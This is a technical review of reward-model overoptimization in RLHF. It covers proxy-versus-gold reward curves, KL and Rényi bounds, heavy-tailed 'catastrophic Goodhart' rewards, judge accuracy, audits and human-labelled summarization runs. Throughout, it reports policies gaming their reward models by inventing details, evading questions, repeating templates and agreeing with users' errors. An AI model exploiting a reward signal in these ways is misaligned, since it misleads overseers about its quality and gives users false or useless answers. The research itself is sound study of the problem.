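If the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the share of the proxy's rise that the gold reward does not match is 0.4. This share ended between 0.41 and 0.66 in the four trained combinations of policy and proxy. In one run, it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. If the proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, the share would have stayed constant. The rise is therefore evidence that the policy was moving toward responses on which the proxy was less reliable.

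A plateau need not contradict the predicted fall. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, and gold reward did drop by 0.067 standard deviations in an exploratory run with a penalty of 0.001. The plateau may also fit Gao and colleagues' formula, which gives x(1 − log x) times the peak reward at x times the peak distance. At x = 1.2, reward is still 98% of the peak, so a run that ends soon after its peak will look flat. But one of Wang and colleagues' runs peaked at step 370 of 600. If the distance d had grown in proportion to the number of steps, as it did in Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, the policy should have lost about 16% of its gain by the end. Either the penalty slowed the policy's movement or the true curve is flatter than the formula predicts. In both cases, a developer could exploit a reward model heavily without ever seeing quality fall.

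### Larger datasets and larger reward models

Aouad and colleagues tested their formula for the value of more comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. According to the formula, the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that the policy may travel. The K part comes from a general bound on how far reward can rise at a given distance. The M part comes from a simple counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy has no information about any others. At best, then, it can pick the best of 2M responses. If gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N responses is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and this grows extremely slowly with N.

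The experiment ran from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase. The logarithm of M rises from 6.4 to 12.6, so its square root rises from 2.53 to 3.55, or by a factor of 1.4. To double the value at 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion. (The curves that Aouad and colleagues fitted also include a constant, so the measured gain need not change by exactly these factors.)

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-n, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, and did slightly better than its square root when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, the advantage of the square root of log M was clearer for the larger proxies. These results are strong evidence that peak gold reward grows very slowly with M, but weaker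 evidence for the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. InstructGPT's data, by contrast, had some 33,000 prompts with at most 36 pairs for each. The new results also show no obvious sign of the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues reported, since one smooth curve fits from 600 upward. Modern base models may need fewer examples before they start to improve.

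The experiment tested how the highest gold reward depends on M, but not the point at which K becomes the limit. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and reweighted sampled responses to imitate the exact solution to the penalized objective, but they trained no policy. The formula also describes how much gold reward is attainable, so it levels off where a real policy's gold reward might decline.

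Wang and colleagues found that adding data helped sooner when they measured exploitation instead of quality. Under best-of-64, the unbacked share of the proxy gain averaged 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. These results, like those of Aouad and colleagues, support the prediction that more comparisons help. Coste and colleagues found that larger datasets and larger reward models both raised final gold reward, with or without ensembles.

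### Accuracy as a guide to training

Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons predicts how well the model will withstand optimization. Later experiments give several reasons to doubt that it does.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size. On the summarization and dialogue tasks, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Training a policy on one of the models increased the disagreement. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that among DPO policies of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward was not clearly related to summary quality.

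Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested the question on short fiction, using reward models that write their verdicts as text. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on about 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the higher-voted story as the better one, and it matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its labels on other story pairs to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some, called Thinking judges, reasoned before giving a verdict and were trained with reinforcement learning. Others, called Answer-Only judges, gave only a verdict and were trained to imitate the gold judge's labels.

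The Thinking judges predicted the gold judge's choices more accurately at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks a winner from each. In seven of eight matched settings, the less accurate Answer-Only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The difference averaged 126 Elo points over all eight settings, equivalent to winning about 67% of direct comparisons.

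In one run with a Thinking judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. This is the familiar overoptimization pattern, here without a numerical reward. A plausible explanation is that held-out accuracy measures the judge's errors on human stories, while training depends on its errors on what the policy has begun to write. Two judges with the same error rate can also push a policy in different directions if they are wrong about different pairs.

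The comparison between the two kinds of judge has two weaknesses. The judges differed in how they learned as well as in whether they reasoned, and the gold judge was itself an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have shared preferences with the Answer-Only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a larger Qwen3 model to compare the resulting stories, it chose those from the Answer-Only policies in just 42 of 80 cases. Their comparison of checkpoints avoids the first weakness because every checkpoint came from the same Thinking judge. A checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%, although this ranking again relied on the gold judge.

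Accuracy still helps distinguish a bad reward model from a decent one. Policies trained against task-trained judges reached a higher peak than those trained against untrained judges, and larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. The effect of policy size is less clear. With a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. Larger policies may find a judge's errors sooner, which would contradict Gao and colleagues' prediction. But Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL distances, and a larger policy might move further from its starting point in each step.

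### Different reward models, different failures

A curve of gold reward against distance does not show what a policy has learned to do wrong. To examine this, Wang and colleagues trained policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.2, that both predicted held-out labels with 79.8% accuracy. They then asked the policies 300 ordinary factual questions and also asked about 300 invented studies, laws, companies and similar things, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". For the invented items, an honest answer is that the model cannot verify that they exist.

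| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions correct | Factual questions unanswered | Invented details | Shift toward a suggested wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% | 57 points |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% | 49 points |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% | 52 points |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% | 64 points |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% | 67 points |
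| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% | 60 points |

Policies trained on the Qwen reward model made up details about almost everything. Policies trained on the Llama reward model made up far less but stopped answering real questions, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. These failures matched the reward models' scores. Before training, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than an honest admission of uncertainty. On the Qwen policy's answers, the Llama reward model did not score invented details higher, and its scores came to favor evasive answers as training went on. Neither reward model could check facts, so each rewarded a different kind of answer that only resembled a good one.

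The Qwen reward model was trained on 3,000 comparisons and the Llama one on 20,000 to reach matched accuracies, so the amount of data, as well as pretraining, may have contributed to the contrast. Either way, a developer who knew only the accuracy of these reward models could not have predicted which failure would follow.

The table's last column concerns sycophancy. Wang and colleagues repeated the factual questions with a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Among responses that gave either the correct answer or the suggested one, the hint raised the share giving the wrong answer by about 60 percentage points before training. Training barely changed this effect. The estimate for the Llama policy trained on the Llama reward model is very uncertain because that policy rarely gave an answer.

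Wang and colleagues explain that sycophancy stayed stable because the proxy reward did not push it up or down. Responses that followed the wrong hint earned about the same proxy reward as responses that did not, although their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. They conjecture that sycophancy would grow under a reward model that favours agreement.

Could occasional checks by a better judge prevent such failures? Wang and colleagues tried auditing a random fraction p of the responses during training. An audited response lost its proxy score and received

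gold score − F · max(0, proxy score − gold score − τ)

where F is the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance for ordinary disagreement. In an invented case with a proxy score of 2, a gold score of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.5, the response would keep its 2 if no audit took place. After an audit, it would get −4.5 with F = 5, and −49.5 with F = 50.

They kept p · F equal to 1, so fines were heavier when audits were rarer. Because gold scores now influenced training, they used separate language models to compare each trained policy with its starting point. With no audits, the trained policy won 66.6% of comparisons. Auditing 2% of responses raised this only to 67.2%, auditing 5% to 70.9%, and auditing 20% to 71.4%. Training on gold scores alone gave 75.7%. Rare, heavy fines seem to work poorly partly because a few very large penalties dominate the updates.

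These audits would be expensive for a company. Each run generated about 307,000 responses, so auditing 5% means judging about 15,000 and auditing 20% means judging about 61,000. People would also have to score each response on the reward model's scale, whereas in ordinary RLHF they only choose between responses. Pausing between rounds of training to collect new comparisons, as Wolf and colleagues simulated in their study of iterated RLHF, fits existing practice better.

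### A language model as the judge

All of these experiments used models to judge the final result. Coste et al., Aouad et al., and Wang et al. used reward models, Raychev et al. used a trained text judge, and Rafailov et al. used GPT-4. Eisenstein et al. began with human labels but scored the trained policies with a reward model and PaLM 2.

Some of these designs address objections to the original experiment. Aouad and colleagues' largest proxy was about a seventeenth the size of their gold model, compared with half in the original experiment. Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward against judges from an unrelated model family, Google's Gemma 4, which agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. They also tested whether a policy benefits from having the same pretraining as the reward model. Reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but training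 did not widen this advantage.

Agreement between models cannot show that people would agree. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, when the gold judge rated the Answer-Only policy highest, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. A judge that compares one pair at a time cannot detect this repetition, but a person who used the model regularly would notice it.

The gold judge also determines which errors the labels can contain. Wang and colleagues' gold models gave lower scores to answers that went along with a user's mistake, so their labels did little to train the reward models to favour agreement. People who like being agreed with would label some of those pairs the other way, and a reward model that correctly predicted their choices could then encourage sycophancy.

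## Why reward grows with the square root of KL, and what Anthropic's runs show

A developer can track proxy reward and KL distance during a real run without new human labels. Bai and colleagues did this for Anthropic's early assistants, using preference models trained on crowdworkers' choices. For much of each run, proxy reward rose roughly linearly with d, the square root of the KL distance.

Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. One series used a 52-billion-parameter preference model for every policy, and the other used a preference model of the same size as each policy. The straight line was clearer in the first series. The smaller policies were harder to keep stable, and some of their runs ended early. They thought this was probably because the comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the answers of a much smaller policy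 were unfamiliar to the preference models.

Policies of different sizes trained against the same preference model had nearly parallel lines, so a given increase in d added about the same amount to the score at every size. Bai and colleagues suggested that a developer could measure the slope on a small policy and add the expected gain to a large policy's starting score, which would give an estimate of the large policy's final score before training it.

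The KL penalty contributed little to the pattern. Its coefficient was 0.001, a fiftieth of the one in OpenAI's summarization project, and the KL distance usually stayed below 100 nats. At 100 nats, the penalty subtracts 0.1 points from the reward. A gap of 0.1 points between two answers corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that a judge will pick the higher-scoring one. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be entirely unnecessary.

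### Small changes to a policy

Anthropic's researchers explain that reward grows in proportion to the square root of the KL distance because a small change to a policy alters the reward in proportion to its size and the KL distance in proportion to its square. Suppose a policy gives a good answer, worth 1, half the time and a bad answer, worth 0, the other half. Moving to 60% good answers raises the average reward by 0.1, at a KL distance of 0.020 nats from the original policy. Moving to 70% instead raises the reward by 0.2, twice as much, at a distance of 0.082 nats, about four times as far.

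The general case takes a few lines of algebra. Let the new policy give response y the probability π₀(y)·(1 + εh(y)). The function h determines which responses gain probability and which lose it, and ε is the size of the change. Probabilities must still sum to one, so h averages zero under the old policy. For small ε, log(1 + εh) is close to εh − ε²h²/2, and the KL distance is

KL ≈ average of (1 + εh)(εh − ε²h²/2) ≈ ε² · Var(h)/2

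The term in ε has disappeared because h averages zero. The change in reward is the average of εh·r, which equals ε times the covariance of h and r. Solving the first equation for ε and substituting it into the second gives

gain ≈ ρσ√(2·KL)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward among the old policy's responses, and ρ is the correlation between h and the reward. The argument holds only if ρ is above zero. Bai and colleagues expected this because nobody had yet optimized the initial policy for the reward, so there was no reason to expect it to be at a maximum, where small changes to the policy have almost no effect on the reward.

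Wording changes that don't affect the score lower ρ, so the policy gains less reward per nat of KL. The parallel lines imply that ρσ was similar for policies of different sizes.

Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF training stays within the range where the quadratic approximation works. That is hard to believe for whole responses, because at 25 nats a typical response from the new policy is e^25, or about 72 billion, times as likely as it was under the old one. The argument is more plausible for individual tokens. The KL distance of a response is the sum of the distances at each token, so 25 nats over a 200-token response is 0.125 nats per token, slightly less than the KL distance from moving a two-way choice from 50/50 to 75/25. At that size, the approximation is within 5% of the true value. The tokens' effects on the reward would also have to be additive,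 which is not guaranteed.

### A ceiling on the gain

Bai and colleagues made the stronger guess that the line might be an upper bound on the reward attainable at a given distance from the initial policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a bound of this form for any reward whose tails, under the initial policy, are no fatter than those of a normal distribution. The bound holds for large changes to the policy as well as small ones.

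Aouad and colleagues give a short proof, which starts from an inequality that holds for any function f of the response:

average of f under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of e^f under π₀)

This is the penalized objective in another form. With f as the reward and a penalty coefficient of 1, the last term is the highest value that any policy can reach. Now let f be t(r − μ), where μ is the initial average reward and t is any positive number. If the reward is normally distributed, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

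gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

Since this is true for every t, the best bound comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2·KL)/σ. The result is

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL)

This is the small-change formula with ρ equal to 1. For a normally distributed reward, the exact solution to the penalized objective reaches the ceiling at every distance, so its reward plotted against d is a perfectly straight line. (That solution lies σ²/(2β²) nats from the start when the penalty coefficient is β. With a coefficient of 0.001 and a spread of one point, the distance would be 500,000 nats, so Anthropic's penalty can't be what kept its runs below 100.)

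Best-of-n sampling provides a simple check of the square-root relationship. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gain is the expected maximum of n normal draws, which the table gives in standard deviations.

| n | KL (nats) | Ceiling | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4.05 | 3.85 |

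Best-of-1,000 therefore gains about 3.2σ out of a possible 3.4σ, so a better algorithm could add very little at the same KL distance. Mroueh points out that no algorithm can exceed this ceiling unless the reward has fatter tails. For moderately fat tails, the ceiling has an extra term proportional to the KL distance itself.

The inequality predates RLHF. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root to Russo and Zou's 2016 work on selection bias, the tendency of a result to look too good when an analyst has chosen it after seeing the data. Choosing the highest-scoring response involves the same kind of selection.

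### The line as evidence about quality

Neither derivation assumes that the reward measures anything worthwhile. Suppose someone gave every possible response a fixed random score drawn from a normal distribution. Best-of-1,000 sampling would still raise the score by 3.2 standard deviations, with a KL of 5.9 nats, but the responses would be no better on average.

The straight lines in Anthropic's runs are only weak evidence that the synthetic curves for true quality carry over to real training. They agree with one half of the first prediction, that proxy reward keeps rising with distance, but a policy whose quality peaked early could produce the same line as one that improved throughout. Similarly, the parallel slopes fit Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies exploit a reward model no more than smaller ones do, but a difference in exploitation would appear in the gap between proxy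 reward and true quality, which a plot of proxy reward alone doesn't show.

The theory also explains only the start of the synthetic curves. True quality is itself a reward, so by the small-change argument it should also start out proportional to d. This matches the first term of the best-of-n formula, αd − βd². It conflicts with the reinforcement learning formula only near the start, where Gao and colleagues already distrusted that formula. Neither argument predicts the downward bend, which is what a developer would most like to predict. Mroueh does derive a reduced ceiling for true reward, but only by assuming that the proxy overestimates quality more and more as the policy moves away from its starting point, which is reasonable but already contains most of the conclusion.

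If the proxy's error had a fixed limit, quality could not collapse while proxy reward kept rising. For example, if the error is at most half a point in either direction, the gain in quality is always within one point of the gain in proxy reward. A large fall in quality therefore requires errors that grow during training. Bai and colleagues looked for such errors with a second preference model, which is a better test than the shape of the line.

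Extrapolating from the line is also unsafe, because it fitted Gao and colleagues' proxy scores poorly. They also tried their gold-reward formulas with a much smaller β, but these predicted too little proxy reward at larger distances for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Some upward curvature is expected even when scores are perfectly normal. In the table above, the gain per unit of d rises from 1.30 standard deviations at n = 10 to 1.34 at n = 10,000, so a line through the early results would underestimate the later ones by about 3%.

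A developer could still use the ceiling as an alarm. If the score rose by more than σ√(2·KL), with σ measured on the initial policy's responses, the reward must have fatter tails than a normal distribution. But the alarm would miss a lot of exploitation, because the ceiling is 14σ at 100 nats and a policy can exploit its reward model without raising the score that far.

### When the reward has a heavy tail

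The ceiling disappears if extreme rewards are common enough to make the distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The average of e^(t(r − μ)) is then infinite for every positive t, so the inequality that produced the ceiling no longer gives a finite limit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance. The construction leaves the policy almost unchanged but makes a few extremely high-scoring responses slightly more likely.

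Suppose that a fraction 1/x³ of the initial policy's responses get a reward above x, for x ≥ 1. One response in a trillion gets a reward above 10,000, and the average reward in this group is 15,000. If a new policy draws from this group once in every 1,000 responses and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 15. Its KL distance from the initial policy is roughly 0.001 · log(10⁹) − 0.001, or 0.02 nats. If the new policy instead draws from responses with rewards above 100,000, but only once in every 10,000 responses, the average reward still rises by about 15, and the KL distance falls to 0.0024 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a KL distance of at least 150 nats.

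These gains in proxy reward can occur without any improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error. If only the error is heavy-tailed, the ceiling still applies to quality. At 0.02 nats, quality with a standard deviation of 1 can change by at most 0.2, and the largest possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL distance does. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a huge proxy reward with no gain in quality. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because even with a coefficient of 1 it would subtract only 0.02 from a gain of 15.

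The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. PPO reinforces only responses that it samples, and it would never sample a response with a probability of one in a trillion unless earlier updates had made it more likely. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training unfolds, and they think reward and KL distance would more likely both keep growing, possibly along with quality. They worry more about developers who cap the KL distance or adjust the penalty to hold it near a target. Once the distance is fixed and the reward is large, a policy may gain more reward by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

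A bounded reward would rule out the problem, since no response could score 10,000, but it can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If the developer clips the profits and losses used as its reward, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward.

### The tails of actual reward models

A reward model that scores text of limited length cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because it has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score. But its scores could still look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy might reach, which is what matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling.

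They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2, Meta's chat model. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier. The Llama texts are the more relevant sample because the theorem concerns the rewards of the policy's own initial responses, and developers don't start with a policy that writes random tokens.

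Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scored too highly. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the Llama average, and Llama would almost never generate it, since its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would gain 0.019 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. Keeping only the best-scoring response in every 600,000 would gain far more for the same divergence. The search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it does not rule out rarer and larger errors.

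The lines in Anthropic's plots also suggest that the reward has no heavy tail. If its policies had reached one, their scores could have risen sharply with little increase in KL, but they rose steadily. This is modest evidence, because a policy might not reach a heavy tail even if one exists.

Light-tailed errors make it harder to explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiments. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the quality of the best-scoring policy grow without limit. Rare but enormous errors would explain the fall, and Kwa and colleagues concede that OpenAI's reward models might have had them, even though the open ones apparently did not. They think it more likely that the errors depend on quality.

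Strong selection can lower quality even when the error depends only a little on quality, as an invented case adapted from one of theirs shows. Let quality follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores above-average (good) responses correctly, but adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of below-average (poor) ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tails are light. About 16% of all responses are good ones that score above 1, and 10% are poor ones that do, so mild selection improves quality. Good responses that score above 4 appear only about once in 30,000 samples, while poor ones appear about once in 190, so strong selection picks poor responses almost every time. Quality therefore rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, although no single error is extreme and a test of the error's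 tails would not have warned the developer.

### Other limits on distance

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with a measure that reacts more strongly to rare responses, the Rényi divergence. For an order α greater than 1, it is

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log(average over π₀ of [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]^α)

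and it approaches the KL distance as α approaches 1. In the example with the trillion-to-one responses, the new policy multiplies their probability by a billion. KL barely registers this because the policy uses them so seldom. The Rényi divergence of order 2 squares the ratio before averaging, which gives 13.8 nats instead of 0.02. Moving to still rarer responses, which lowered the KL distance to 0.0024, raises the Rényi divergence to 16.1.

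Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on this divergence also limits the reward, provided that the probability of the reward exceeding x falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to a change of scale, for some positive θ. The ceiling grows roughly as the divergence to the power 1/θ. For normal tails θ is 2, which gives the square root again. For θ below 1 the tails are heavy and the ceiling rises faster than the divergence, but it is still finite. The proof doesn't cover even heavier tails, such as 1/x³. They also show that best-of-n is fairly safe, because it multiplies the probability of a response by at most n. With n = 1,000, a response with a probability of one in a trillion can rise to at most one in a billion.

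Zhang and colleagues also considered open reward models approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails to see their effect on training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small proxy fitted to Anthropic's published comparisons, and used a larger reward model for the gold score. To make the proxy's tails heavy, they raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. With the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004. The order of the responses stays the same, so the proxy's measured accuracy on comparisons does not change.

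In these runs, the proxy reward under a KL penalty generally kept rising while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the Rényi penalties, because all the runs used the same penalty coefficient and the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL distance for any given policy. The Rényi runs were therefore more strongly restrained, and some of the KL runs might have avoided the collapse with a larger coefficient.

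Their last experiment trained a policy on the unaltered scores of a recent open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, in an artificial set-up that let the policy search for strings of tokens regardless of meaning. Under the KL penalty, the policy's rewards developed a heavy upper tail, and an independent reward model's scores for the same responses rose and then fell. This tail appeared in the rewards of a policy already in training, whereas the theorem by Kwa and colleagues concerns the rewards of the initial policy. A reward model can therefore pass a test on ordinary responses and still give extreme scores to responses the policy eventually produces in training.

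## Experiments with human labels: does quality rise and then fall?

Two years before Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of gold reward, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar curve with human judges of summaries. They trained policies with PPO against one reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimization improved the policies. Under stronger optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

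This supports the first prediction of the synthetic experiments without relying on a gold model. It is also fairly clear evidence of reward-model error, because the reward model no longer predicted the choices of the kind of labeler who had produced its training data.

### How far the summarization policies moved

Lowering the penalty greatly increased the KL distance. In three runs on this reward model, penalties (β) of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. Halving the penalty therefore increased the distance fivefold, compared with the fourfold increase expected for the exact solution with a normally distributed reward, where distance is proportional to 1/β².

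Stiennon and colleagues published summaries from a policy at a KL distance of 250 nats from the supervised model. At roughly 50 tokens per summary, that is 5 nats per token, so a typical token was about 150 times as likely under this policy as under the supervised model. One summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". All eight published examples follow much the same template, with three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", the word "dumbass" and a plea containing "pls". They still give the gist of each post.

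The reward model had little training data on such text. Only about 2,600 of its roughly 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with PPO, and that policy was just 1.8 nats from its starting point. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation that the fall comes mostly from extremal Goodhart, in which the policy leaves the range where the proxy is reliable.

One part of the template, the closing plea for help, may have a more specific cause. Stiennon and colleagues tested their final reward models on posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. When they added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time. The overoptimized policy had trained on an earlier reward model of the same size. If that model had the same weakness, a policy could exploit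 it by ending every summary with a plea for help.

The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the altered version higher only 26% of the time. But it did worse on another test, which compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice. It scored the single title higher in 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the smaller model. Larger reward models may be more robust on average, as the synthetic experiments predict, but they can still have errors that smaller ones lack.

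The summarization curve can only partly test the formula for reinforcement learning. If quality peaked at 10 nats, the distance OpenAI later gave as typical for settings such as summarization, the formula predicts that at 250 nats the gold reward would be below its starting value by about three times its gain at the peak. The published samples are bad enough to be consistent with a large fall, but the human data cannot confirm its size. Labelers only chose between summaries, so once a policy loses every comparison, its win rate cannot fall further even if its summaries get worse.

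The fall might also have come later with the final reward model, which was trained on about 65,000 comparisons. Around 12,000 of the additional comparisons involved policies between 3.8 and 19 nats from their start, so the training data included many more summaries from trained policies. The smaller of the two final policies ended 18 nats from its start, and labelers preferred its summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. So at 18 nats the policy was still much better than supervised training alone could make it, although its quality may already have peaked.

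### Accuracy on a trained policy's own summaries

In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often the final reward models predicted labelers' choices between two summaries from the same policy.

| Source of both summaries | Agreement between labelers | 1.3B reward model and labelers | 6.7B reward model and labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 65.8% | 70.8% |
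| 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B policy after PPO | 60.4% | 57.4% | 62.3% |

Both reward models were less accurate on the PPO policy's summaries, but most of the drop probably came from harder comparisons rather than overoptimization. The labelers also agreed with each other less on these summaries, by about ten percentage points, though that estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 5.9 points for the PPO policy. The larger reward model still predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

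This check cannot detect a flaw shared by all of a policy's summaries. If both summaries in a pair end with the same misspelled plea, the labeler has to choose between them on other grounds, and the reward model may still predict the choice correctly. Labelers can expose a shared flaw only by comparing the policy's summaries with text from another source, as they did for the human-judged curve.

### InstructGPT and the KL penalty

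Gao and colleagues predicted that a KL penalty has the same effect on quality as stopping early. To test this with people, a developer would need labelers to compare penalized and unpenalized policies at the same KL distance. The summarization curve cannot test the prediction, because all its policies were trained with a penalty, which varied in strength.

Ouyang and colleagues increased InstructGPT's penalty for a different purpose. They had found that RLHF lowered the model's performance on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, and they wanted to reverse this. With a larger penalty, the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly, and performance on the two benchmarks never fully recovered. Penalizing distance from the original GPT-3 instead of from the supervised model gave similar results.

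Another remedy worked better. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · average of log π(pretraining text)

With a suitable γ, performance on both benchmarks recovered and the reward fell only slightly. The difference makes sense because the KL penalty applies to every change in the policy's answers to customer prompts, including useful ones, while the added term preserves the model's ability to predict general text. Labelers' preferences changed little when the researchers added this term.

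A stronger penalty lowered the reward, as early stopping would also have done. But this was proxy reward, so the result does not show whether the penalty prevented any overoptimization.

Human judgments of InstructGPT mostly concern finished models. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to a supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, so the policy improved substantially even though it was 29 times as large as its 6-billion-parameter reward model. This only weakly supports the prediction that larger policies do not overoptimize more, because judgments of a single finished model cannot show whether quality peaked earlier in training.

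Ouyang and colleagues also hired labelers who had produced none of the training data. These new labelers had preferences similar to those of the original labelers, so InstructGPT had not merely learned the original group's tastes. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An improvement under both sets of priorities is harder to explain as exploitation of one set of instructions. The new labelers could still share the original labelers' misunderstandings of what customers wanted.

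### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning under human judges

Stiennon and colleagues also asked labelers to judge summaries chosen by best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, or 6.6 nats. The summaries were selected with either one of three learned reward models or ROUGE, an older automatic measure of a summary's overlap with a reference. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, or chance, on summaries from a policy trained on human feedback.

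Stiennon and colleagues' labelers judged best-of-n and PPO policies to be of similar quality at equal average reward, although the PPO policies were further from the supervised model in KL. This supports Gao and colleagues' later conclusions that reinforcement learning uses more KL distance for the same improvement, and that proxy reward is a better scale than KL distance for comparing the two methods. Stiennon and colleagues did not publish the underlying measurements, so it is hard to tell how similar the quality was.

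Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, found a larger difference between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. They trained a 175-billion-parameter model to imitate people who answered questions with a text-based web browser, then improved it with a reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's answers 68% of the time. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, the win rate against the imitation model was only 58%. These win rates correspond to gains of 0.75 and 0.32 points on the Bradley–Terry scale.

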